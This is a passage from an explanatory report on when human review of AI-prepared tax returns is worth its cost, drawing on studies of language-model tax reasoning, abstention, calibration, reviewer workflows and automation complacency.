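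If those answers are realistic, checking one's own draft costs little. Suppose an hour of checking catches half of all errors and an error costs $400. If that hour is valued at $6.40, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 3.2%. At a wage of $25 an hour, the threshold is 12.5%. A person who dislikes tax work less than economists assume should therefore keep checking drafts until the AI reaches a lower error rate.

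Worry enters the formula differently from the other losses, because a taxpayer may worry even about a correct return. Every review therefore brings relief, whether or not it finds an error, so we subtract the value of that relief from the review's cost. If a $60 review gives her $20 worth of relief, the threshold in the original example falls from 10.7% to 7.1%. If the relief is worth $60, she should buy the review even when the draft is certain to be right. The full $72 is too high a value for relief, because it probably includes money that people expected to lose, and no review removes all the risk.

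The authority loses tax that it never collects, staff time spent on corrections and some of the public's trust. Suppose that half of all wrong drafts overstate the tax by $600 and half understate it by $2,000, and that the IRS finds one understatement in ten. A taxpayer whose understatement comes to light has to pay the $2,000, which she owed all along, plus $500 in penalties, interest and time. A wrong draft costs her, on average,

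½ × $600 + ½ × 10% × $500 = $325

The IRS loses the tax in nine understatements out of ten and spends, say, $300 on correcting the tenth:

½ × (90% × $2,000 + 10% × $300) = $915

If a review costs $60 and catches 70% of errors, the error rate above which it is worthwhile is 26% for the taxpayer and 9.4% for the IRS. If 15% of drafts are wrong, the taxpayer can reasonably skip the review, but the IRS would want her to have it. Including a dollar value for lost trust would lower the IRS's threshold further.

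An economist could object that neither figure is a loss to society, because the taxpayer keeps any unpaid tax and the Treasury keeps any overpayment. In *Accuracy, Complexity, and the Income Tax*, Kaplow instead values accuracy for its effects on incentives and the distribution of income, and asks whether taxpayers have too much or too little reason to determine their income correctly. A government taking this approach would count the work of correcting errors and the unfairness of taxing people with the same income differently, but not every dollar of missing revenue, so its threshold could be well above 9.4%.

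The taxpayer's $325 also holds only if she ignores what she gains from undetected mistakes. If she counts it, a wrong draft leaves her $575 better off on average. For example, the receptionist's draft could omit the cash from her two weddings and show a refund $400 too high, and she could notice the error but file anyway. This counts as a miss in the catch rate because the return is still wrong, even though her review found the error.

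NIAS's *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* describes an experiment by Wilco van Dijk and colleagues that suggests this temptation is common. Participants had to report the correct tax on returns that were blank, correctly filled in, or filled in with a figure too high or too low. Compliance was lowest when the figure was too low. Asking participants to confirm that each amount was accurate improved compliance only when the figure was too high.

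The catch rate therefore depends on who benefits from the error. If taxpayers corrected only 20% of understatements, the authority's threshold in the example would rise from 9.4% to 33%. The errors would do as much harm as before, but taxpayers' review would prevent little of it, so the authority would do better to pay for a different check.

### An attempt to price real errors

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, by William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme (August 2025), replaces the invented *L* with one based on actual penalties. It uses a set of test cases called SARA, introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020). SARA is based on nine sections of the US tax code, simplified so that nobody needs outside sources to apply them. It contains 100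 cases in which the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes, most of them short paragraphs about invented people. SARA also includes a version of all the rules and facts translated by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logic, which gets every case right.

A logic program lists rules and facts, and separate software, called a solver, works out what follows from them. *DeonticBench* (2026) includes one for a SARA case. One of its rules taxes a surviving spouse at 15% on income up to $36,900. For income between $36,900 and $89,150, the tax is $5,535 plus 28% of the amount over $36,900. For a taxable income of $50,000, the solver returns $9,203. These are SARA's simplified rates, not current ones. Like a tax engine, the solver avoids arithmetic slips but still gives wrong answers when its inputs are wrong. An auditor can also follow each of its steps.

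The researchers compared three methods. In direct calculation, the model read the rules and the case and worked out the tax itself. In full translation, it wrote both the rules and the facts as a Prolog program, and a solver then computed the tax. In the third method, people had already translated the rules, so the model translated only the facts, with five similar solved cases as examples. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar.

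The system declined whenever a program failed to run or took longer than ten seconds. In some tests, it also declined unless two separate attempts gave the same answer.

The researchers then priced each outcome as follows:

- If the answer was too high, the cost was the whole overpayment.
- If it was too low by enough to count as a substantial understatement, the cost was the 20% penalty.
- If it was too low by less than that, the cost was zero.
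- If the system declined, the cost was $270, the IRS's estimate of what the average American spends on filing.

The average over the 100 cases is the system's break-even price. A company would have to charge at least this price per return to compensate customers for these costs and pay $270 for an expert whenever its system declined. The price excludes the cost of running the model, which was under $1 per case.

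The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek families and from OpenAI, whose newest model in the group was GPT-5. They date from autumn 2024 to August 2025, so all are at least a generation old. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, always decline | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
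| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, full translation | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct, two answers must agree | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94.20 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, rules translated by people | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, same, two answers must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

o3 got fewer cases wrong than GPT-4.1 when calculating directly, but its errors cost twelve times as much in total. A buyer who compared only error rates would have picked the more expensive system. With full translation, o3's price fell to less than a fifth of the $270 people spend now.

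GPT-5's $15.78 is the lowest price in the study, but it depends on people translating the rules first. That was a serious obstacle for the full tax code in 2025, but it is smaller now. Han and colleagues found that GPT-6 can write a working tax program from the IRS's forms and instructions.

These prices should not be treated as the cost of errors on an ordinary return. The average tax in SARA's first release was $81,693 and the median was $17,400, compared with $2,792 for the receptionist. The cases also give the model every fact it needs.

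The break-even prices also reflect the taxpayer's losses much more closely than the tax authority's. A $4,000 overstatement of tax counts as a $4,000 loss, but a $4,000 understatement counts as no loss. The researchers included a mock system that told everyone they owed no tax, and its break-even price was $16,227. Because that price consists of penalties of 20% of the unpaid tax, the unpaid tax itself averaged more than $81,000 per return, and the price includes none of it.

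### When declining to answer saves money

Declining is worthwhile when the expected loss from answering is greater than the cost of the alternative. In the study, the alternative costs $270, so declining is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > $270. This is the same as the review rule when a reviewer costs $270 and catches every error.

When DeepSeek-R1 answered every question, its 26 errors cost about $1,170 each. Requiring two answers to agree turned 14 of those errors and 8 correct answers into refusals, which cost $5,940 in total. The remaining 12 errors averaged $290, so the total cost of errors fell by about $27,000, for a net saving of about $21,000.

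For GPT-5 with the translated rules, the same precaution nearly doubled the cost. It removed three errors but added five refusals at $270 each. The cost of errors stayed at $228 across the 100 cases, so the three removed were apparently small understatements of tax, which the study counts as costing nothing. A tax authority that counted the missing tax might still prefer the more cautious system. The study's discussion section lists the $15.78 figure for the version that requires agreement, but its results table lists it for the version that doesn't.

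Too much caution can also raise the price. GPT-4.1 made no errors when it had to reach the same answer directly and by translating the facts, but it declined 53 cases and the price was $143.10. When it only had to reach the same answer from two translations of the facts, it made five errors and the price was $40.08.

The $270 is probably too low. It leaves out the cost of the expert's mistakes, and human preparers do make mistakes. If those mistakes cost a customer $200 on average, the cost of DeepSeek-R1 with two agreeing answers rises from $94 to $138. The study also leaves out the 13 hours of the taxpayer's time included in the IRS's estimate, which would add about $83 at Choi and Jurow Kleiman's hourly rate.

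Filing without review requires a system that declines the right cases, and models are uneven at that. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, altered SARA cases by removing a number the calculation needed or adding a contradiction, such as saying that Alice and Bob file jointly and then that they file separately. The models could return a tax figure or nothing. When a number was missing, the four models that did best on unaltered cases almost never reproduced the original answer. When facts conflicted, they declined at most 15% of the time. In 63% to 76% of the conflicting cases, they returned a figure within 10% of the unaltered case's answer, with no sign of a problem.

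The same four models detected 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked separately to check only the facts. When that check was used to block answers, all six models in the study declined more of the contradictory cases, between 70% and 83% of them. Blocking also lowered accuracy on the unaltered cases by up to 5.1 percentage points, because the check sometimes reported a conflict where there was none.

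Whether such a check saves money depends on how often clients contradict themselves. Suppose 4 returns in 100 contain a contradiction, and the check stops 3 of those and 5 sound returns. At $270 each, the 8 refusals cost $2,160, so each contradiction caught has to prevent a loss of at least $720 for the check to break even. A real product could do this more cheaply by asking Alice how she is filing.

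### Objections to deciding by average cost

An average can be a poor guide when a few errors are enormous. In Jurayj's study, Llama 3.3 got 91 cases wrong by direct calculation, at an average cost of $1,066 per return. When it translated the cases into Prolog, it declined 56 and got only 43 wrong, but the average cost rose to $252,028, plus or minus $414,050. That wide uncertainty suggests that a few absurdly large overstatements produced nearly all of the cost.

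A tester can miss the same problem. If 99 errors in 100 cost $100 and the other costs $70,100, the average is $800, as in the original example. But a tester who looked at 100 errors would have a 37% chance of seeing no large one, in which case she would put *L* at $100 and the threshold at 86% instead of 10.7%. A company with a million customers could afford an occasional $70,100 loss if it had promised to cover it, but most families could not. Lonkar proposes separate limits for critical errors, which a system has to meet however good its average is. For tax, that could mean a limit on the share of drafts that are wrong by more than, say, $5,000.

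People on low incomes are a harder case because a dollar figure may not capture how an error affects them. If a mistake delays a $4,000 refund by six months, the interest at 8% a year is $160, and a $60 review is worth its cost only if more than 54% of drafts are wrong. But if the person needed the refund for rent, the delay might lead to fees, borrowing and a move that cost $1,000 altogether, and the threshold would fall to 8.6%.

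Counting each dollar for more when the taxpayer is poor lowers the threshold if someone else covers the review, as when a volunteer checks the draft for free. If she pays for the review herself, *c* and *L* rise together and their ratio stays the same. Low-income filers may also face a larger *L* even before this weighting. According to Jurayj and colleagues, inaccuracies cost these communities more, partly because IRS audits of them so often succeed.

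The formula considers only the average loss, so it treats a million independent $100 mistakes and one $100 mistake repeated on a million returns as equally bad. The repeated mistake may be worse for the tax authority, which would have to correct all the returns at once. It also makes some reviews far more valuable than the formula implies. A reviewer who catches a $100 error on one return saves $100, but if she reports it and the company fixes the rule for 30,000 other returns, she saves another $3 million. Reviewing a sample of returns can therefore be worthwhile even when reviewing every return costs more than it saves.

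The last difficulty is that *L* depends on the review. A taxpayer who checked her return and missed the error has a better chance of avoiding a penalty than one who never looked. Suppose that $120 of the $800 average loss is a penalty that a careful review would have prevented. The review then saves $800 when it catches an error and $120 when it doesn't, so the threshold becomes

60 / (0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 120) ≈ 10.1%

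The effect is small here, but it grows with the chance that the IRS finds the error. Jurayj and colleagues assumed that relying on an AI system is not negligent in itself. If a court disagreed, a 20% penalty would also apply to the small understatements that they assumed carried no penalty, and a $3,000 understatement could cost $600.

Counting the penalty makes sense for a taxpayer deciding under current law. A government deciding whether to change that law would be reasoning in a circle if it did the same, because part of the benefit of review would be avoiding the government's own penalty for skipping it. The government would have to leave that penalty out of *L* and ask whether catching errors is still worth the cost of review.

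## How human checking of AI-prepared returns is designed

The formula for the review threshold takes the catch rate as given, but a firm partly sets that rate when it decides what its reviewers do. A reviewer who spends an hour preparing the receptionist's return again will find different mistakes than one who spends the hour comparing it with last year's. The best check for a firm depends on which mistakes its AI system makes and which of them cost the most.

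### Six forms of check

| Form of check | What the checker does | Errors it tends to find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent re-preparation | Prepares the return again without seeing the draft, then compares the two | Misread documents, wrong categories, misapplied rules | Facts that neither preparer learned, and mistakes that both made |
| Tracing to source | Matches each figure on the draft to a document | Misread or invented figures | Correct figures on the wrong line, and income with no document |
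| Comparison with last year | Looks for items that are new, missing or very different | A forgotten employer, a misplaced decimal point | Omitted facts that are new this year, and old mistakes repeated |
| Flagged items only | Examines what the software marks as doubtful | Problems the software's designers anticipated | Errors that look normal to the software |
| Random sampling | Picks some returns by chance and checks them fully | Errors of any kind, including unexpected ones | Everything on returns outside the sample |
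| Second AI system | Has another model, or another run of the same one, examine the draft | Contradictions, copying errors, odd results | Facts missing from the file, and mistakes both systems make |

Re-preparation is the most thorough of these checks, but it takes about as long as preparing the return by hand, so a firm that did it for every client would gain nothing from the AI draft. It makes more sense for a small sample or for returns with a lot of money at stake.

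The errors a checker can find by tracing depend on where she starts. If she starts from the draft, she can find a deduction that no document supports. But if the AI system skipped the 1099 from the receptionist's wedding agency, the draft has no figure for her to trace. To find that error, she has to start from the documents and look for each one on the return. In *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, published in The Tax Adviser in August 2026, former IRS commissioner Danny Werfel writes that misread or omitted documents can affect a return without triggering any obvious warning.

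Comparing the return with last year's is quick and can catch a missing document. If the receptionist reported $4,000 from weddings last year and nothing this year, someone should ask why. The comparison doesn't help if this was her first year as a photographer. If last year's preparer wrongly listed her as head of household, it can even make the same mistake look correct this year.

A firm that checks a random 10% of its returns and catches 80% of the errors on them corrects only 8% of all its errors. Sampling is more useful for discovering kinds of error that nobody thought to flag. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Circular 230 AI guidance explained* notes that practitioners covered by Circular 230 have to review every document that AI generates. They can therefore use flags and samples to decide which returns to check most closely, but they can't skip any.

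### Why an omitted fact is invisible on the return

Two hotel receptionists could have identical W-2s, 1099s and family circumstances, except that one also photographed two weddings for cash. If she never mentions the cash, their draft returns will be identical, but hers will be wrong. A reviewer who sees only the finished returns would have no basis for approving the correct one and rejecting the other.

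More time or expertise would not help the reviewer, because the fact that distinguishes the two women is not on the page. The source documents would not help either, since they are the same in both files. The reviewer might notice a hint, such as camera equipment that seems too expensive for the income reported, but she can't correct the return until someone tells her about the cash.

### Dividing the questions between taxpayer and professional

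A taxpayer and a professional can catch different errors, because the taxpayer knows the facts of the year but rarely the law, and the professional knows the law but not the facts. Suppose ten drafts are wrong, four because a fact is wrong or missing and six because the software misapplied a rule. A taxpayer who knows no tax law can catch at most the first four, and a professional who sees only a file consistent with the wrong facts can catch at most the other six. Together they could catch all ten if each is asked the right questions.

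Asking a taxpayer to "review your return" mostly means asking her questions that a professional should answer. She can't be expected to know whether she qualifies as head of household, but she can probably say where her son slept during the year. A better design splits each legal conclusion into facts she can confirm and a rule that someone else applies.

| Subject | Question for the taxpayer | Question for the professional |
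|---|---|---|
| Filing status | How many nights did your son sleep at your home, and who paid the household bills? | Do these facts meet the test for head of household? |
| Income | Did anyone pay you in cash, or in any other way that produced no form? | Where does this income go, and does she owe self-employment tax on it? |
| Camera | How much of its use was for paid work, and do you have a record? | How much of the cost can she deduct, and are the records good enough? |
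| Childcare | Did you pay anyone to look after your son while you worked? | Does the cost qualify for a credit? |

In the Dutch experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, compliance was lowest when the prefilled figure favoured the taxpayer. It therefore seems wise to ask about cash before showing the refund, so that the receptionist does not see it shrink as she answers.

An AI agent can ask all the questions in the middle column. The professional should then review the interview as well as the return, because the form doesn't show whether the agent asked about cash income. At the end, the receptionist could confirm a one-page list of the facts, which she is more likely to understand than the completed schedules.

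### Choosing returns by the AI's confidence

A firm with too few reviewers to check every return could have the AI system rate its confidence in each draft, then send the least certain ones to a person. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the firm reviews the 200 with the lowest ratings. Those 200 might contain 40 of the wrong drafts if low confidence is a good sign of error, but only about 10, as in a random 200, if confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

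To set a cut-off in advance, the firm also needs the ratings to be calibrated, which means that drafts rated 95% likely to be right are right about 95% of the time.

Language models can be very confident in wrong answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot study in which GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about court holdings (the legal points that courts decided) and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. In one version of the test, some questions had no correct option, and the model could decline to choose. It picked a wrong holding in 60% of those questions, with an average confidence of 91. Its calibration error, roughly the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 29 percentage points, compared with 7 and 8 for two specialised decision models.

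The ratings had some value. When the researchers rejected every answer with a confidence below 90, the number of wrong picks fell to about the same level as when they let a decision model veto answers. But finding such a cut-off requires questions with known answers, which for tax would mean a set of returns with verified answers that resemble those of the firm's own clients. The firm would be wise to recheck the cut-off whenever the vendor changed the model. A firm that had just picked 80 because it sounded cautious would probably have let many wrong answers through.

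Training models to reason step by step can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. Sadowski and Chudziak cite a test of 20 models in which this training reduced that ability by 24% on average.

Even a well-calibrated confidence rating covers only the information the system has been given. An agent could read the receptionist's documents perfectly and be right to rate its work at 99%, but the return would still omit her cash income.

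### A second AI system as the checker

A vendor can have AI prepare a return twice and accept the draft only if the two attempts agree, rather than rely on the model's opinion of its own work. The benefit depends on how the second attempt differs from the first. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* tests both repeating a method and changing it. The table gives the paper's results for OpenAI's o3 on 100 simplified tax cases.

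| How o3 reached an answer | Right | Wrong | Sent to a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct calculation | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Two direct calculations that agree | 41 | 17 | 42 |
| A direct calculation and a Prolog program that agree | 52 | 10 | 38 |

Changing the method was better in every column than using the same one twice. When o3 calculated the tax directly twice, it often made the same mistake both times. Part of the gain probably comes from Prolog, which was already the better method for o3 on its own.

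A poor checker rejects correct drafts as well as wrong ones. With DeepSeek-R1, changing the method cut wrong answers from 12 to 3, but it also cut right answers from 66 to 34 because over half of the model's Prolog programs failed to produce an answer.

Requiring an AI to reach the same answer twice doesn't reliably remove the expensive errors either. When GPT-5 had to do this by direct calculation, its wrong answers fell from 24 to 9, but the average cost of a wrong answer rose from about $1,250 to $1,890 under the study's pricing.

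Another option is to have the second system check the facts without calculating anything. In Sadowski and Chudziak's experiment, a separate check like this exposed most of the contradictions the models had missed while calculating.

The same model did both jobs in that experiment. This isolates the effect of the task, but as the researchers acknowledge, it also makes the solver and the checker more likely to make the same errors. The contradictions were explicit and concerned marriage, filing status or the number of dependents. A real file might contain a school letter with the father's address on it, which suggests but doesn't prove that the boy lives there.

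A second AI system is therefore most useful for finding mistakes that are visible in the file. It could find the receptionist's cash only if it asked her about it.

### What reviewers see in professional software

Ready to Review from Thomson Reuters shows the reviewer links to source documents, a two-year comparison, the remaining warnings grouped by category, and a "guardrail view" of how each AI agent reasoned through the return. The reviewer checks the return for accuracy, completeness and support for each position.

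This design combines tracing, comparison and flags, but the agents resolve the warnings they can before the reviewer starts. If an agent resolved one wrongly, the reviewer may have to look through its reasoning to find out.

Thomson Reuters claims on its product page that automated extraction reduces errors and ensures "that nothing gets missed", but gives no error rate. The launch announcement by Beastrom quotes a partner at one early adopter who estimated that it saved about an hour of preparation on each simple return. This estimate does not measure how many drafts were wrong.

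Instead (2026) describes its review process in more detail. An AI system checks a 1040 in 17 sections before the reviewer opens it. She then sees a workpaper that links every value to its source, and two tabs. One tab lists the checks that the return passed. The other lists the problems found, rated from critical to low, with the figures involved. She decides whether each problem is a real error, an acceptable position or a false alarm, and marks it as addressed or not. She corrects real errors in the workpaper, and the software carries the changes to the return.

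Amounts on W-2s and 1099s must match exactly, but some checks on totals allow a $10 difference. The software also deliberately leaves out trivial items because, according to the company Instead, too many would teach reviewers to skim. This is sensible, but it makes reviewers depend more on the company's view of what is trivial.

The firm is responsible for making sure the source documents are complete. If the receptionist had been paid in cash, neither tab would show it, so someone at the firm still has to ask her.

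For firms that want to try its product, Instead suggests three measures: returns reviewed per week, time per review, and the share of findings that lead to a material correction. None of them counts errors that both the AI system and the reviewer missed, so a firm could improve on all three and still file more wrong returns than before. To check for missed errors, it would have to re-prepare some of the approved returns independently.

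### Expert checks for consumers

Consumer products sell at least two different services as expert review. TurboTax's *What is an Expert Review and how can I schedule one?* describes one of them, a conversation with an expert. The software first checks the calculations and looks for missing forms and data. The customer then tells the expert what she is worried about and can share her screen. The expert will not have looked at the return beforehand. This may work well for questions the customer already has, but it is unlikely to reveal a mistake she doesn't suspect unless the expert happens to ask about it.

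TurboTax's *What if I need my return completely reviewed?* describes the fuller service, in which an expert reviews every line of the return. The customer uploads more documents and answers questions, and the work takes a few business days. The customer and the expert then go through the result together, and the expert signs and files the return. TurboTax adds that IRS rules require the expert to sign if the advice has a substantial effect on the return.

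H&R Block, the tax preparation chain, sells a similar service. According to its *Tax Pro Review*, the customer prepares her return online and uploads her documents. A tax professional reviews everything, asks for missing information, gets her approval for any changes, then signs and files. This typically takes up to three days. The listed price is $65 on top of the $65 Deluxe software, plus $49 for each state, so the review costs close to the $60 assumed in the threshold example. H&R Block offered new clients the review at no extra charge until 15 February, according to *Tax Pro Review Free for New Clients with Purchase of DIY Products* (2026).

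In H&R Block's version, AI answers the customer's questions, but the customer still prepares the return. A professional could review an AI draft in the same way but would need to ask the customer more questions, because someone who uploaded a folder may not have thought about her facts the way she would have if she had typed in every figure.

TurboTax and H&R Block both advertise "100%" accuracy guarantees. TurboTax's *Tax Return Lifetime Guarantee* promises to pay penalties and interest caused by an expert's error, so its "100%" is not a measured accuracy rate. H&R Block's Canadian page, *Do It Yourself Tax Software*, claims that 39% of customers who had an expert review received more money. It does not report how many reviews led to a smaller refund or how many errors the experts missed.

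### When the check remains only on paper

Werfel's framework in The Tax Adviser sorts 15 risks for tax preparers into five layers, with technical risks at the bottom and failures of professional practice just above them. The higher layers cover legal trouble, lost business and the loss of expertise. An invented deduction, for example, is at first a technical error. It becomes a failure of practice if a junior associate accepts it without checking, and it can become a legal problem once the firm files the return. Werfel advises firms to focus most of their effort on the bottom layers, where errors are easier to stop.

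All three of his practice risks concern the human check. A preparer may accept an answer because it sounds confident, or treat a probable answer as a definitive one. The third risk, "control dilution", arises when AI increases the number of returns a firm handles, so each gets less scrutiny even though the written procedures stay the same. TaxGPT projects that a firm could review five times as many returns with its system. If a firm with 100 hours for review went from 1,000 returns to 5,000, the time for each would fall from 6 minutes to 72 seconds.

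Werfel recommends more independent verification and introducing AI gradually. A firm might first let the AI system summarise documents, and let it draft tax positions only after testing that the human reviewers' checks work. He also warns that staff who learn the software instead of the tax law may lose the ability to catch its errors. His framework draws on published research and his experience at the IRS. It does not estimate how often these failures happen, so it is more useful as a list of things to test than as evidence that human review of AI work fails.

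### Spending 100 hours on 1,000 returns

A firm with limited time has to choose between checking every return briefly and checking some of them thoroughly. As an invented example, suppose it has 1,000 draft returns, each with at most one error. The 800 simple ones contain 16 errors and the 200 complex ones contain 34.

If the firm divides 100 hours equally, each return gets 6 minutes. At a catch rate of 30%, reviewers find 15 of the 50 errors and miss the other 35.

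The firm could instead spend 25 minutes on every complex return and 10 minutes on each of 100 simple ones picked at random, which also takes 100 hours.

| Group | Errors at the start | Review | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 complex returns | 34 | 25 minutes each, 80% catch rate | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| 100 sampled simple returns | 2 | 10 minutes each, 50% catch rate | 1 | 1 |
| 700 other simple returns | 14 | None | 0 | 14 |
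| Total | 50 | 100 hours | 28.2 | 21.8 |

The second plan leaves about 22 errors, 13 fewer than the first, and takes no extra time. It would still leave no more errors than the first if the longer reviews caught only 41% of the errors on complex returns, rather than 80%.

It depends much more on sorting the returns correctly. If the firm swaps 40 complex returns with 40 simple ones at random, the number of errors left rises to about 26, still well below 35. But sorting mistakes are unlikely to be random, because a missing fact can make a return both wrong and apparently simple. If the agent never learns that the receptionist photographs weddings, her return looks like one with a single W-2, so it goes into the pile that gets little review.

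Suppose 18 of the 34 wrong complex returns end up in the simple pile for this reason, and 18 correct simple returns end up in the complex pile. The plan then leaves about 35 errors, so the firm gains nothing from sorting. If any more wrong returns are misplaced, the firm would do better to spend 6 minutes on every return. The firm can reduce this risk by sorting on the client's interview and last year's return as well as on the draft.

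Checking the sample of simple returns is the only part of the plan that could reveal the 18 misplaced returns. It takes nearly 17 hours to catch one error this way, compared with about 3 hours on the complex returns. The sample would include about two of the misplaced returns, and at a 50% catch rate the reviewers would expect to recognise one. There is still nearly a one-in-three chance that they would find none.

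## Whether people check less as the AI improves

The plans for spending 100 hours on 1,000 returns assumed fixed catch rates, such as 80% for a 25-minute review. But a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 60 drafts in a row may spend less time on the next one, or spend the same time and notice less.

Reviewers can sensibly check less as the AI improves, because drafts that are rarely wrong need less checking. Checking less than the system's actual error rate warrants is called automation complacency. Automation bias is a separate problem, in which someone follows a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it. Suppose an AI agent lists a receptionist as head of household although her son lived mostly with his father. A complacent reviewer approves the filing status without opening the interview notes, while a reviewer with automation bias reads in the notes that the boy spent 200 nights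 at his father's and approves it anyway.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied both effects by letting automation work correctly for a while before it failed. It either gave wrong advice, which can trigger automation bias, or gave none when it should have, which exposes complacency. In tax, the equivalents would be a wrong filing status and a missing warning about a 1099 that the agent skipped.

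A firm can't tell from its time records whether reviewers are sensibly saving time or becoming complacent, because reviews get shorter either way. It would also have to know how much checking a better draft needs.

### How much checking a better draft deserves

Suppose each extra minute of review finds fewer errors than the last, so that *a* minutes of checking miss a share e^(−*ka*) of the errors. The constant *k* sets how quickly the reviewer finds them. If a minute costs *c* and an uncaught error costs *L*, the expected cost per draft is

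*c* × *a* + *p* × *L* × e^(−*ka*)

The first part is the cost of the review and the second is the expected loss from errors it misses. Another minute is worth spending as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. The cheapest effort is therefore

*a* = (1/*k*) × ln(*kpL*/*c*)

With that much checking, the residual error rate is

*p* × e^(−*ka*) = *c* / (*kL*)

This last formula no longer includes the draft error rate. For example, suppose a minute of checking costs $1, an error costs $800 and *k* is 0.1, so that a reviewer finds 63% of errors in ten minutes.

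| Draft error rate | Minutes of checking | Errors missed | Returns wrong when filed | Expected cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 (cheapest) | 12.5% | 1.25% | $31 |
| 4% | 12 (cheapest) | 31% | 1.25% | $22 |
| 4% | 4 | 67% | 2.7% | $25 |
| 1.25% | 0 (cheapest) | 100% | 1.25% | $10 |

When the draft error rate falls from 10% to 4%, the review time that minimizes total cost falls from about 21 minutes to 12, and 1.25% of filed returns are wrong in both cases. If a reviewer cuts her time to 4 minutes instead, 2.7% of filed returns are wrong, more than twice the share before the AI improved. The total cost per return is still about $5 lower than with the worse AI, so a firm that tracks only total cost might regard the change as a success.

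Once the draft error rate falls to 1.25%, even the first minute of review isn't worth the dollar it costs. The threshold is higher for a fixed-price review, because the buyer has to take all 21 minutes or none. That review catches 87.5% of errors, so it stops paying for itself at a draft error rate of about 3%. At that rate, a reviewer who could choose her own time would still spend nearly 9 minutes.

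All-or-nothing reviews can also make filed returns less accurate as the AI improves, even if nobody is careless. In the earlier example, a $60 review that catches 70% of errors is worthwhile when 15% of drafts are wrong, and it leaves 4.5% wrong when filed. If the AI improves until only 8% of drafts are wrong, it becomes cheaper to drop the review, and 8% are then wrong when filed. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* proves a similar result for a model in which a fixed amount of effort guarantees the right decision. Decisions are always right if the AI is useless, because people always make the effort, or if it is perfect. When the AI is somewhere in between, people accept the recommendations that look safe enough, and some of those are wrong.

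The flexible model also assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to find as the old ones. But better AI may eliminate the obvious mistakes first. If *k* halves to 0.05 as the draft error rate falls to 4%, the cheapest review takes about 9 minutes and leaves 2.5% of returns wrong. More checking would find some of those errors, but it would cost more than it saved.

### Judging the AI by the errors one finds

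A reviewer needs to know the draft error rate to use these formulas, but she sees only the errors she catches. Suppose the true rate stays at 4% and her first estimate is correct. After each filing season, she replaces her estimate with the share of drafts in which she found an error, and adjusts her review time to match.

| Season | Error rate she assumes | Minutes per draft | Drafts in which she finds an error | Returns wrong when filed |
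|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 11.6 | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 7.9 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 5.6 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 3.1 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0 | None | 4.0% |

The reviewer finds fewer errors each year because she spends less time looking, but she concludes that the AI is getting better. By the fifth tax season she has stopped checking the returns, although the AI hasn't changed and she has never knowingly been careless.

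The same habit does little harm when more drafts are wrong. If 10% are wrong, her estimate of the error rate settles at about 8.5%, she keeps spending about 19 minutes on each draft, and about 1.5% of returns are wrong when filed. With these costs, she eventually stops checking only if fewer than 5% of drafts are wrong. This complacency therefore becomes a danger as the AI gets more accurate. Re-preparing some of the approved returns would reveal it.

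### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested his own model on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and chose which candidates to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from the results of an international skills test, so he knew the right answers.

The recruiters were randomly assigned to an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, a perfect one, or none. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the recruiters judged 32 more without feedback. The table shows averages from those 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

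| AI assistance | Right decisions | Seconds per application | Decisions that followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 | n/a |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 30 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 | 85% |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the worse AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than recruiters with no AI. Those with the better AI didn't take this extra care, but the phrase "falling asleep" overstates what happened, because they still spent about as long as recruiters with no AI.

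The evidence that better AI made recruiters less accurate is weak. The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be chance (p-value = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision by how confident the recruiter was in it. On that measure the worse AI's advantage was larger, but only borderline statistically significant.

If following the AI means making the decision it recommended, the averages imply that recruiters overruled about half of the better AI's wrong recommendations and about 22% of its right ones, compared with about 95% and 31% for the worse AI. These estimates are very uncertain, because recruiters who were right only 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have caught 95% of the AI's mistakes. But the estimates suggest that recruiters with the worse AI disagreed with it more often even when it was right.

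Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment and would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The better AI would have got 85% right on its own, and the recruiters using it brought that down to 74%. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described one AI as performing "very well" and the other "well", and he suspects that any effect came from this wording rather than the accuracy figures. He is more optimistic about the result on time.

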